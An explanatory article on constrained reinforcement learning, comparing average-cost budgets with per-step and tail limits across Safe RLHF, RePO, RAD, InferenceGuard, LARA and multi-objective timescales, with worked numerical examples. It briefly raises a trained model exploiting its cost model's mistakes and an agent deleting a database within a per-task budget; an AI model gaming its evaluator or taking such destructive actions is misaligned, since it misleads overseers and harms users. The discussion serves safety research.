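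Iterated CVaR can be lower than the average over a smaller tail, because it also includes what happens after a good first event, where the cost is much lower. In the original example, with two chance events and α = 0.05, treatment 2 has an iterated CVaR of 0.2, while its average cost over the worst 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of patients is 0.52.

Iterated CVaR is also not always stricter than ordinary CVaR. Suppose that C's disaster could strike at any step with a probability of about 0.105%, or 10% per episode. With α = 0.1, iterated CVaR can raise the probability at each step to at most 1.05%, which gives a value of about 131, compared with 200 for ordinary CVaR. C still far exceeds a limit of 20.

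Learning can be very slow under iterated CVaR because a state the agent almost never visits can determine a policy's value. *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that, on some problems, an agent's losses while learning must include a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With α = 0.1 and ten steps, this factor is about 30,000.

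Some problems are easier. The upper bound of Du and colleagues replaces the exponential factor with one that depends on how rarely the agent visits the least likely reachable state, whenever that factor is smaller. If every policy that can reach a given state at a given step does so in at least one episode out of 10,000, the factor is at most 100. In the limit where α approaches zero, the agent only has to learn which transitions are possible, not how likely they are, and Du and colleagues prove that its total loss then stops growing with the number of episodes.

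Iterated CVaR still doesn't prevent offsetting between steps. The recursion adds the cost of the current action in full and takes the tail average only over what happens next. If B's severe step always comes at step 60, nothing is random, so iterated CVaR equals the total cost, 20. Random timing doesn't change this, because the total is 20 whenever the severe step comes. A and B therefore both meet a limit of 20.

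To reject B, the designer has to change how the recursion combines steps. Replacing the sum with a maximum gives

value of action a in state s = the larger of c(s, a) and CVaR_α(value of the next state).

B then has a value of 20, which exceeds a per-step limit of 1. A tail average would also correct the underestimate in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' method. In the earlier example, they estimated a peak of 1 although the cost could reach 4, and a tail average at α = 0.1 would give 4. Like any limit on the worst step, though, a limit on this average would still allow a lapse at every step.

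## Does this happen when language models are trained to be safe?

A large language model writes its answer to a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often adjust such models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. The second model's score serves as the reward. Helpfulness and safety can conflict, since the most complete answer to a question about building a weapon is also the most harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore scored the two separately and treated harm as a cost with a limit.

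Their method uses a CMDP in which each answer is an episode and each token is a step. The limit applies to the average cost over all prompts, so a very safe answer to one prompt can offset an unsafe answer to another.

### How Safe RLHF scores harm

The annotators count an answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They also rank answers to the same prompt, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together, and gives each answer a single number C such that

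probability that an answer is harmful = σ(C)

probability that answer 1 is more harmful than answer 2 = σ(C₁ − C₂),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Harmful answers get positive costs and safe answers get negative ones, so this is a signed cost.

On this scale, making a safe answer even safer can lower its cost a lot. Suppose two answers have costs of −3 and −2, which correspond to a 5% and a 12% chance of being harmful. If training moves these costs to −10 and 5, the average stays at −2.5, but the first answer's chance of being harmful falls to almost zero while the second's rises to 99%.

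Dai and colleagues started from a stricter requirement, that every answer the model might give should have a cost of at most zero. They judged this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replaced it with a limit on the average:

E[C] ≤ d.

The budget d was 0 in the first of three rounds of training and −3 in the other two. The paper describes the budget as a way to control the probability of harmful answers, but the control is weak when costs are signed. If no answer can cost less than −10, the earlier bound for signed costs means that a budget of −3 still allows up to 70% of answers to be harmful, and a budget of 0 guarantees nothing useful.

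During training, the method adjusts the Lagrange multiplier λ in the usual way, using a moving average of recent costs. With the first round's settings, an average cost of −2.5 lowers λ from 1 to about 0.975 in one update, even if half the answers are harmful. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for multimodal models, uses the same rule.

Lowering the penalty makes sense because a model under too much pressure to be safe gives unhelpful answers. When Dai and colleagues tried fixed penalties instead, weights of 5 or more favoured safety too heavily and weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too heavily. Safe RLHF also worked well overall, so limiting the average didn't prevent a large improvement. Human annotators found that the starting model, Alpaca-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts. After three rounds, the figure was 2.45%. The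 constraint wasn't the only cause of this improvement, because the team also added new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers in the second and third rounds.

### "Safety compensation"

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls offsetting between answers "safety compensation". In its example, a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a budget of 0 even though its second answer is unsafe.

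They wanted to restore the requirement that every answer cost at most zero. This is an almost-sure constraint, and they enforce it by clipping the cost of each answer before averaging:

E[[C]+] = 0.

In the example, the clipped costs are 0 and 5 and average 2.5, so the penalty rises, whereas Safe RLHF would lower it. Clipping also changes which answers the model is trained to improve. Under Safe RLHF, lowering the cost of the safe answer from −10 to −11 reduces the total penalty as much as lowering the cost of the unsafe one from 5 to 4. With clipped costs, only the second change reduces the penalty.

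Each training step of their method, RePO, works as follows:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
2. The method divides the answers into safe ones, with a cost of at most zero, and unsafe ones.
3. For safe answers, it trains the model only to be more helpful. For unsafe answers, it trains on reward minus λ times cost, divided by 1 + λ to keep the two groups on a similar scale.
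4. It raises λ in proportion to the average clipped cost, up to a fixed maximum.

With clipped costs, λ can never fall. Peng and colleagues prove that the original constraint is equivalent to a problem in which the penalty can grow without limit. In practice they cap the penalty, which weakens this result slightly because the reward for a sufficiently helpful unsafe answer may still exceed the penalty.

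The most direct test of their idea started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average did not make it safer. We would expect this from the rule for λ, because this method does not raise the penalty when the average cost is below the limit. Training with clipped costs reduced the number of unsafe answers.

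### How much clipping helped

Peng and colleagues also compared finished models. They used Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, small models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often much larger current models give unsafe answers.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
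| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO (clipped) | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Basic fine-tuning | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO (clipped) | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

Clipping reduced the share of answers that the cost model classified as unsafe from 9.4% to 3.9% on Alpaca-7B and from 23.3% to 8.5% on Llama3.2-3B. On both models, Safe RLHF kept the average cost well below the budget of 0 while still giving many unsafe answers. The budget would have allowed far more unsafe answers. For example, if Alpaca's safe answers had an average cost of −13.8 and its unsafe ones an average of 10, the overall average would stay at or below 0 until about 58% of answers were unsafe.

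The evidence is weaker that Safe RLHF traded safety on some prompts for helpfulness. If it had, we'd expect its models to be more helpful than those trained with clipped costs, but they were less helpful. Their average harm was also far below the permitted limit. Training may simply have failed to fix the unsafe answers, and with the average so low, there was little pressure to fix them.

Peng and colleagues describe the comparison as an ablation, a test that removes one component to measure its effect. It is close to one, but clipping changed more than one thing. λ could no longer fall, and safe answers no longer received any training on cost. For Alpaca-7B, they also had access to a Safe RLHF model already published by its developers. If they used that model in the comparison, its training may have differed in other ways, which would make the Llama3.2-3B result the better test.

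Average cost fell by 1.35 on Alpaca-7B and 5.51 on Llama3.2-3B, along with the share of unsafe answers. Some of this drop in cost is automatic, because turning an unsafe answer into a safe one lowers the average. But RePO may also have been better at reducing cost in general. Comparing models with the same average cost would separate the two explanations.

The cost model that guided training also judged the results, so a trained model could have learned to exploit the cost model's mistakes. GPT-4's verdicts make this less of a worry, because RePO still came out well ahead, though GPT-4 rated a much smaller share of every model's answers safe. The two judges sometimes ranked the methods differently. On Alpaca-7B, a third method, SACPO, had a smaller share of safe answers than Safe RLHF according to the cost model (80.72% for SACPO) but a larger share according to GPT-4 (59.50%). The disagreement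 may come partly from the prompts, which were largely different for GPT-4.

### Confidence about the average

A model can also appear to meet its limit because the test prompts happened to be easy. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this using a method called HC-RLHF. It holds back some prompts for a final safety test, which computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

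average cost + t × (standard deviation / √n) ≤ d.

Here n is the number of test prompts, and t depends on how much confidence the designer wants. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model at all. During training, it uses a deliberately pessimistic version of the same bound, so that the model is more likely to pass. Chittepu and colleagues prove that HC-RLHF returns a model whose average cost is over the limit with at most a chosen probability, such as 5%. (The version of the test above relies on the sample average being roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples.)

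Safe answers can still offset unsafe ones, because the confidence bound applies to the average cost. Suppose half of a model's answers are safe, with a cost of −10, and half are unsafe, with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5. With 1,000 test prompts and 95% confidence, the upper bound is about −2.1, so the model passes with a budget of 0. With only 20 prompts, split equally between safe and unsafe answers, the bound would be about 0.5 and the model would fail. More test prompts make it easier for this model to pass, because they give stronger evidence that its average cost is below zero.

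### Limits on the worst answers

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, tried to control the whole distribution of costs. Their method, RAD, sorts the trained model's answers and the starting model's answers by cost, from safest to most harmful, then compares the two lists rank by rank. At each rank it measures how much the trained model has improved, counting zero if it has got worse. The weighted sum of these improvements must reach a target.

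The weights determine how much each rank counts. They can be equal across all ranks or increase gradually towards the most harmful ones. Putting all the weight on the most harmful ranks gives a version based on CVaR, the average cost of the worst fraction of answers.

With equal weights, RAD's constraint can allow even more offsetting than a limit on the average. Suppose every answer of the starting model costs 0 and the target is an improvement of 10. A trained model gives nine answers that cost −12 and one that costs 100. The nine better answers contribute 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, and the tenth counts as zero improvement, so the model meets the target. Its average cost is only −0.8, so a budget of −10 on the average would reject it. RAD would also reject it if all the weight were on the worst tenth.

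Chittepu and colleagues prove that RAD reduces the weighted risk by the full target only if no rank that carries weight gets worse. They say training usually brings such deterioration close to zero, but the constraint doesn't require this.

In the experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, RAD had an improvement target of 10. Safe RLHF had a budget of −10, which was comparable because the starting model's average cost was about zero. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, compared with 92% of RAD's with equal weights and 97% with CVaR weights.

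The CVaR version also had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, achieving about 92% of Safe RLHF's reduction, but it gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers. This helps with the question that the RePO comparison left open, because the share of unsafe answers fell while the average rose. Average cost can therefore rank two language models in the wrong order if the goal is to have fewer unsafe answers.

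But the reward model preferred the CVaR version's answers less often than Safe RLHF's, and the gain also seems to have been smaller on unfamiliar prompts. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. This is close to a draw, since the win and loss rates each varied by about 7 percentage points between the three training runs. Versions that increased the weight gradually did somewhat better, and one of them won 30.4% of comparisons and lost 20.7%. Concentrating on the tail didn't always help, though. When a version focused on a single rank, the cost model rated only 88% of its answers safe, with large differences between runs.

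### Offsetting within one answer

Safe RLHF assigns a cost only at the last token, when the cost model scores the finished answer. Costs aren't summed across tokens, so harmless sentences can't offset a dangerous one that way. They could still affect the score for the whole answer, though the rule that a safe answer must pose no risk in any category makes this less likely.

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) add up costs within an answer. They score the partial answer for harm as the model writes, so that they can stop an unsafe answer early, and they set a budget for the total. With a budget of 10, an answer of 200 tokens with a cost of 0.05 each just passes. So does an otherwise harmless answer in which a single token, perhaps the one that completes a dangerous instruction, has a cost of 9.

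Their method, InferenceGuard, applies Sauté RL's remaining budget and penalty to text without changing the language model. The model writes several possible continuations, and InferenceGuard keeps the most promising ones and repeats the process until the answer is complete. When costs are available only for finished answers, a small neural network uses the model's internal state to predict whether a continuation will stay within budget and how good the final answer will be. If none of the continuations looks safe, InferenceGuard avoids the tokens it has already tried, so that the next attempts differ more.

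Ji and colleagues extend Sauté RL's almost-sure guarantee to language models. The guarantee holds if the model has some way to answer without running out of budget and if, as in Sauté RL, costs are non-negative. Dai and colleagues' cost model gives safe text negative scores, so its scores would have to be clipped or shifted first.

In tests with a budget of 10, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of answers within budget on Alpaca-7B and 100% on Beaver-7B-v3, a model that had already had safety training. The first figure is well short of the theorem's guarantee because the theorem is about the best possible policy, whereas InferenceGuard can only choose among the continuations it samples, using an imperfect prediction and a finite penalty. Alpaca-7B often produces harmful text, so the search may sometimes find no safe continuation.

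Ji and colleagues also report that the highest total cost stayed just below the budget while reward was as high as possible. This fits the theory that the best policy uses up its budget whenever harm brings reward. However, the report can't be true of every answer on Alpaca-7B, where about 9% exceeded the budget.

The experiments compared InferenceGuard with several methods that subtract a fixed λ times the cost from the reward. Some of these had a reasonable average cost, but all of them exceeded the budget on some prompts and were needlessly cautious on others, the same pattern Peng and colleagues found in training. A method called ARGS often stayed within budget by giving very short answers, which were safe but not very useful.

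The same issue arises when a language model acts as an agent that runs commands on a computer, where each command is a step and the whole task is the episode. A budget per task could allow one command that deletes a database, just as a budget per episode allows policy B's severe step, while a limit per command could allow a little damage at every command. The experiments of Dai, Peng and Ji and their colleagues all score answers to single prompts, so they don't measure how much harm each kind of limit would prevent in an agent.

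### A return to the average

In July 2026, some of the researchers behind RAD went back to a limit on average cost. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged, like InferenceGuard, but choose answers by the score

helpfulness − λ × cost.

Their method, LARA, finds λ from a small set of prompts. As λ increases, the average cost of the chosen answers never rises, so a binary search can find the value of λ that meets the budget. The designer doesn't have to guess the penalty, retrain the model or track a budget through each answer, and the score works with many existing methods for choosing answers. The paper acknowledges that a limit on the average can miss rare but severe failures, a weakness it accepts in exchange for a simpler method.

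The calculation of λ corresponds to the constraint for methods that choose among complete answers. For methods that use the score to pick one token at a time, Chittepu and colleagues describe LARA as a heuristic. They tested the first kind by having Llama-3.2-3B write 20 answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score:

| Budget for average cost | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
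| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | – | Not achievable |

The average stayed within every achievable budget. The penalty rises steeply near the end because the method can only choose among answers the model has already written. At a budget of −4.00, LARA had the best balance of helpfulness and harm, as scored by separate models, among the methods that leave the model unchanged. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better.

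When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, changing λ made little difference to LARA's results. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models, so its two ratings seem to have partly measured one overall quality. This is a reason for some caution about GPT judges in the other experiments.

LARA can still choose a harmful answer when a safe one is available. Suppose λ is 0.6 and one answer has a helpfulness of 10 and a cost of 5, while another has a helpfulness of 3 and a cost of −5. Their scores, helpfulness minus λ times cost, are 7 and 6, so LARA picks the first. Safe answers to other prompts then keep the average cost within budget.

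For complete answers, a designer could prevent this by discarding every candidate above a fixed cost and having the model refuse if none is left. This would require a cost scale with a meaningful dividing line between safe and unsafe answers. Dai and colleagues' cost model has one because it learns from safety labels. The cost model for LARA learns only from comparisons between answers, which would be the same if every cost were 5 points higher. Chittepu and colleagues therefore set the budget relative to how harmful each starting model was, at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen. With such a cost model, a limit on single answers would first require people to label which answers are acceptable.

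## When should good steps be allowed to offset bad ones?

A budget is the right limit when only the total matters, as with the charge in a car's battery. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024), a monograph on problems that run indefinitely, gives the example of a wireless sender that must keep its average power within a limit while sending as many data packets as possible. The sender can save power by waiting until the channel is good or until many packets have built up.

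Suppose there are 100 time slots and the channel is good in a random half of them. Sending a packet takes 1 unit of power when the channel is good and 4 when it is bad. With a budget of 50 units, a sender that waits for good slots can send 50 packets. Splitting the budget evenly would limit the sender to 0.5 units per slot, which isn't enough to send anything. If the designer instead allowed 1 unit in each of 50 slots chosen in advance, only about half of those slots would be good, so the sender could send about 25 packets.

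Sun and colleagues, whose video-game player faces the same difficulty, add that correcting an agent one step at a time can be short-sighted, while a constraint on the whole episode accounts for later steps. A budget can also be easier to specify. Wang and colleagues set theirs in watts. The usual alternative is a bonus for gentle commands, but the designer picks its weight by hand, and that weight doesn't correspond to any particular level of power.

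Regulators accept offsetting for some harms to people, too. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) gives the example of a substance with an eight-hour average limit of 100 parts per million (ppm). A worker breathes air at 150 ppm for two hours, 75 ppm for two hours and 50 ppm for four. The average is 81.25 ppm, so the exposure is acceptable, even though the concentration was 50% above the limit for a quarter of the shift.

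For other harms, a good average does little to make up for a severe violation. Kushwaha and colleagues list drug doses, radiation therapy and the voltage of power grids among the cases that need a limit at every step. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) agrees that most grid limits must hold at every instant, although a cumulative limit can suit quantities that may briefly exceed their normal range. The review also reports that some studies turn strict voltage limits into cumulative ones partly because this makes the problem simpler. That is a poor reason, because simplifying the problem does not affect whether a brief surge damages equipment.

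A designer can test a proposed budget by imagining that the agent uses all of it in one step. If that would do no more harm than spreading the same amount over many steps, the budget is a sufficient constraint. If it would do more, the harm arises over a shorter period than the budget covers.

### Three places to judge harm

Researchers have studied this question of timescale in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent receives several kinds of reward. They use a utility function to combine the rewards into a single score. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three points at which to apply the function.

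Under scalarised expected returns (SER), a designer averages the totals over many episodes and then applies the utility function. This suits a company that edits thousands of videos a day and cares about its average delay and power use. Under expected scalarised returns (ESR), the designer applies the function to each episode's total and then averages the results. This suits a patient, who goes through a treatment only once and gains nothing from a good average over other patients. Under returns of scalarised rewards (RSR), the designer applies the function to each step before adding anything up. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises faster than the force of the impact, so many light bumps don't add up to one violent crash.

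If the judgement of harm is linear, all three approaches agree. Suppose that each unit of cost counts as 3 units of harm. Policies A, B and C then do 60 units of harm each, wherever the multiplication happens. But suppose that harm is the square of the cost:

| Where the squaring happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After averaging over episodes (SER) | 20² = 400 | 20² = 400 | 20² = 400 |
| On each episode's total (ESR) | 20² = 400 | 20² = 400 | 0.1 × 200² = 4,000 |
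| At each step (RSR) | 100 × 0.2² = 4 | 20² = 400 | 0.1 × 200² = 4,000 |

Squaring after averaging can't separate the three policies because their averages are the same. Squaring each episode's total separates C from A and B, and squaring each step's cost separates all three. An ordinary budget belongs in the top row because it only tests whether an average is within a limit. An almost-sure budget applies to every episode, and an almost-sure per-step limit applies to every step.

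The shape of the function matters as much as its position. If harm were the square root of the cost at each step, A would score 44.7, B 4.5 and C 1.4. C would look safest because a function that flattens out at high costs gives a lower score when harm is concentrated than when it is spread out.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recommend ESR when the outcome of each episode matters and SER when the average over many episodes does. Researchers agree less about judging single steps. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the utility function can be applied only to the total accumulated reward, not to each step's reward. That rule makes sense if people value the total, as with money earned. But it would leave no way to treat one violent crash as worse than many bumps unless the designer had already built the difference into the reward.

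### Why one placement can't stand in for another

A designer usually can't make an agent judge whole episodes by adjusting the cost of each step. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that no standard risk-averse utility function of an episode's total can be written as a reward for single steps that ignores what happened before. This is because a step's effect on the utility depends on the total so far. If the total cost is squared, for example, a cost of 2 adds 4 when it comes first, but 12² − 10² = 44 when the agent has already accumulated a cost of 10.

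The same difficulty affects the standard algorithms, which work by adding up rewards. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) warned in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that non-linear utility functions can break this additivity, and that restoring it can make the decision problem far larger.

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) restores it by letting the agent observe its accumulated total, much as Sauté RL lets an agent observe its remaining budget. Each step then counts for how much it changes the utility of the total, such as the 44 above, and these changes add up to the utility of the whole episode. The method can also apply another function after averaging, so it combines ESR and SER. It learns from existing data.

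Their small example shows how much the two can differ. The score is the product of two objectives (strictly, its logarithm, which gives the same ranking). Two extreme actions each favour one objective, and a third action is a compromise. Choosing between the extremes at random scores 25 if the designer averages first (SER), but only 9 if each episode is scored separately (ESR). The compromise scores 16 either way. For instance, the extremes could yield 9 and 1 or 1 and 9, and the compromise 4 and 4. SER therefore favours lopsided episodes that balance out on average, while ESR favours balance in every episode.

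### Three workers and a toxic task

Mertens and colleagues argue that some problems need all three judgements at once, and they use toxic exposure as their example. A high dose in one day can cause immediate injury, while smaller doses can do damage over a month or over years. They invented a work rota in which three workers share three tasks for 30 days, with one task each per day. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by 1 minus the worker's skill, plus some random variation. Without the variation, the doses are:

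| | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Worker 2 (skill 0.6) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Worker 3 (skill 0.2) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

An S-shaped curve converts each dose into a safety score. The score is close to 1 at low doses and close to 0 at high ones, and it is 0.5 at a daily dose of 25 or a monthly dose of 400. The total is the sum of the workers' scores, with a maximum of 3.

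The agent trained on each month's total (ESR) rotated the workers and kept each one's monthly total near 400, though some daily doses exceeded 25. The agent trained on the average month (SER) mostly protected workers 1 and 2 at the expense of worker 3. The agent trained on daily doses (RSR) tended to leave each worker on the task that matched their skill. Mertens and colleagues also multiplied the three scores to form a combined objective, and the agent trained on it gave worker 3 the most toxic task even more often than the SER agent did.

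They present the study as a proof of concept, with three training runs per method and dose distributions from 50 simulated months. A bigger problem is that each objective had its own training algorithm, so the differences may come from the algorithms. We can check by working out the scores of three simple rotas, again without the random variation:

| Rota | Monthly doses, workers 1 to 3 | Daily score | Monthly score | Combined score |
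|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker keeps the task that matches their skill | 525, 300, 240 | 2.98 | 1.92 | 10.9 |
| Rotation that equalises monthly doses | 406, 406, 406 | 2.7 | 1.40 | 5.3 |
| Worker 3 always does task 1, worker 1 task 2 | 188, 120, 1,680 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 7.9 |

(Without random variation, every month is an average month, so ESR and SER give the same monthly score. The combined score is the daily score times the square of the monthly score.)

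On the monthly score, sacrificing worker 3 is the best of these rotas and equal doses are the worst, so the agent that kept everyone near 400 seems not to have found the best policy for its own objective. On the combined score, matching tasks to skills beats the sacrifice, so the combined agent probably didn't find its best policy either. Roughly allowing for random variation changes the scores but not these rankings. The study shows that the timescales can conflict, but it is weak evidence about which policy each objective favours.

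The monthly score favours the sacrifice because it adds up the workers' scores, so two safe workers can make up for one who is badly harmed. Worker 3's score is already almost zero at a monthly dose of 600, and a dose of 1,680 hardly lowers it further. Multiplying the daily and monthly scores doesn't prevent this, because each is already a sum over the workers. The product also lets a high score on one timescale make up for a low score on another, which Mertens and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for the sacrifice, even though they compare multiplication to a logical "and".

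Strict limits would give a different answer. With a limit of 25 per day, only worker 1 can do task 1, and doing it every day adds up to 525 in a month. No rota can therefore meet both the daily limit and a monthly limit of 400. Even without the daily limit, someone always gets at least 406. Dividing each dose by 1 minus the worker's skill gives back the toxicities, which total 105 a day, or 3,150 a month, whatever the rota. If everyone has the same monthly dose D, then

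D/0.25 + D/0.4 + D/0.8 = 3,150, so D ≈ 406.

An agent that ranks rotas by score can always find a "best" one, even if that rota poisons someone. If the agent must instead keep within a set of limits, it may find that no rota meets them, and the employer can then see that the problem lies outside the rota. Mertens and colleagues reach the same practical conclusion, that the employer needs more workers or better protection.

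### Utility functions that discourage large losses

A softer approach is to make large losses count for much more than large gains. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas tested several such functions in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (2022). The most successful, SFELLA, scores a positive amount x as ln(x + 1) and a negative amount as 1 − e^(−x), then adds the scores for all objectives. A loss of 3 on one objective scores −19.1, while a gain of a million on another scores only 13.8, too little to offset the loss. A loss of 1 scores −1.7, which a gain of about 4.6 can offset.

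SFELLA limits offsetting between objectives more than between steps. Smith and colleagues apply it to the agent's estimates of future totals, not to the reward at each step. Good steps can therefore still offset a severely bad one for the same objective before SFELLA has any effect.

One of their experiments also supports some offsetting over time. An agent had to gather food, drink and gold from different places, with an empty space between them. With an older function, MORE, which pushed the agent to keep its needs in balance at all times, it spent 29.5% of its time in the empty space. With SFELLA it spent 27.6% of its time there and gathered more food, without a significant loss of drink or gold. Smith and colleagues conclude that the result was fairer over time when the function did not insist on balance at every step.

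However, an agent can stock up on food and drink. In a later post, *Research agenda for training aligned AIs*, Pihlakas distinguishes resources that an agent can collect ahead of time from needs that it must meet reasonably well at all times, such as a body's need to regulate its temperature. Pihlakas compares these needs to constraints but doesn't recommend giving them absolute priority.

Smith and colleagues' results show the risk of a softer approach such as SFELLA. In a task based on the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent can reach its goal faster by pushing a box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck. After training, a method that applies a threshold to side effects before considering speed scored 40, while SFELLA averaged 4.36. Trapping the box scores −4, so the SFELLA agents seem to have taken the safe route in only about a fifth of runs. SFELLA also scored 40 when the researchers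 made the signal for side effects ten times stronger. When they made it ten times weaker, both methods trapped the box, so the threshold method also depended on the signal's scale.

Thresholds can also leave an agent unable to act. In another task, the thresholded agent sometimes picked up two bottles and then didn't carry them anywhere, because it might drop one. Smith and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as the number of objectives grows, since every action may then harm something. They suggest that the agent ask a person what to do.

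### A budget and a per-step limit together

When harm arises on two timescales, the direct solution is to set a limit for each. In the shortcut example, where the shortcut earns 30 and costs 20 and each lapse earns 1 and costs 1, a budget of 20 and a per-step limit of 1 have these effects:

| Limit | Best policy | Reward | Total cost | Highest cost of a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget only | Shortcut | 30 | 20 | 20 |
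| Per-step limit only | 99 lapses | 99 | 99 | 1 |
| Both | 20 lapses | 20 | 20 | 1 |

Adding the per-step limit to the budget rules out the severe step but reduces the agent's reward by 10 units. If the shortcut earned only 15, the agent wouldn't take it anyway, and the extra limit wouldn't reduce its reward. With both limits, the agent can still choose when to commit its lapses. Tomashevskiy's shield, which allows each step an even share of the remaining budget, would make the agent save nearly all of them for the last 20 steps.

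Regulators often combine limits in this way. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2016) sets both an eight-hour average limit and a ceiling for some airborne substances. Exposure may exceed the ceiling only briefly and only up to a stated peak. In an early version of the rule, OSHA used benzene as an example, with an average limit of 10 ppm and a ceiling of 25 ppm. A worker could spend up to 10 minutes of a shift above the ceiling, but never above 50 ppm, and lower exposures during the rest of the shift had to offset that time. After 10 minutes at 50 ppm, exposure over the other 470 minutes could average at most about 9.1 ppm.

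Radiation limits work similarly over years. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* gives the recommended limit for workers as an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years, with no single year above 50. A worker may receive 50 in each of two years and nothing in the other three, but may not receive the five-year total of 100 in one year.

Radiation therapy needs an upper limit on the dose in each session and a lower limit on the total dose. Mertens and colleagues point out that doctors spread the radiation over several sessions to spare the surrounding organs, but the total must still be enough to kill the tumour.

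Even a ceiling involves some averaging. For construction sites, eCFR's *Gases, vapors, fumes, dusts, and mists* (the online edition of the US rule) gives some substances a ceiling that exposure must never exceed. If an employer can't measure exposure continuously, the ceiling applies to 15-minute averages. With a ceiling of 5 ppm, one minute at 75 ppm and then 14 minutes of clean air would pass. A designer who sets a per-step limit for an agent also chooses an averaging period, because harm can still average out within a step. The step should therefore be no longer than the time in which serious harm can occur.

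Combining the limits in the shortcut example still allows offsetting between episodes and between rounds of training. With the shortcut ruled out, the 99 remaining lapses all offer the same reward per unit of cost, so the agent commits all of them when the penalty λ is below 1 and none when it is above 1. Suppose λ starts at 0 and, after each round, rises by 0.01 for each unit of cost over the budget or falls by 0.01 for each unit under it. It rises to 0.79 and then 1.58, falls by 0.2 per round to 0.98, and rises again to 1.77. From then on, the agent commits 99 lapses in about one round out of five and none in the others. The average cost is close to the budget of 20 and no step costs more than 1, but each round with lapses costs almost five times the budget.

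The designer can prevent this by requiring the agent to stay within the budget in every episode and letting it track how much it has used. The agent then stops after 20 lapses in each episode and still earns 20, the most any policy can earn under the two limits.
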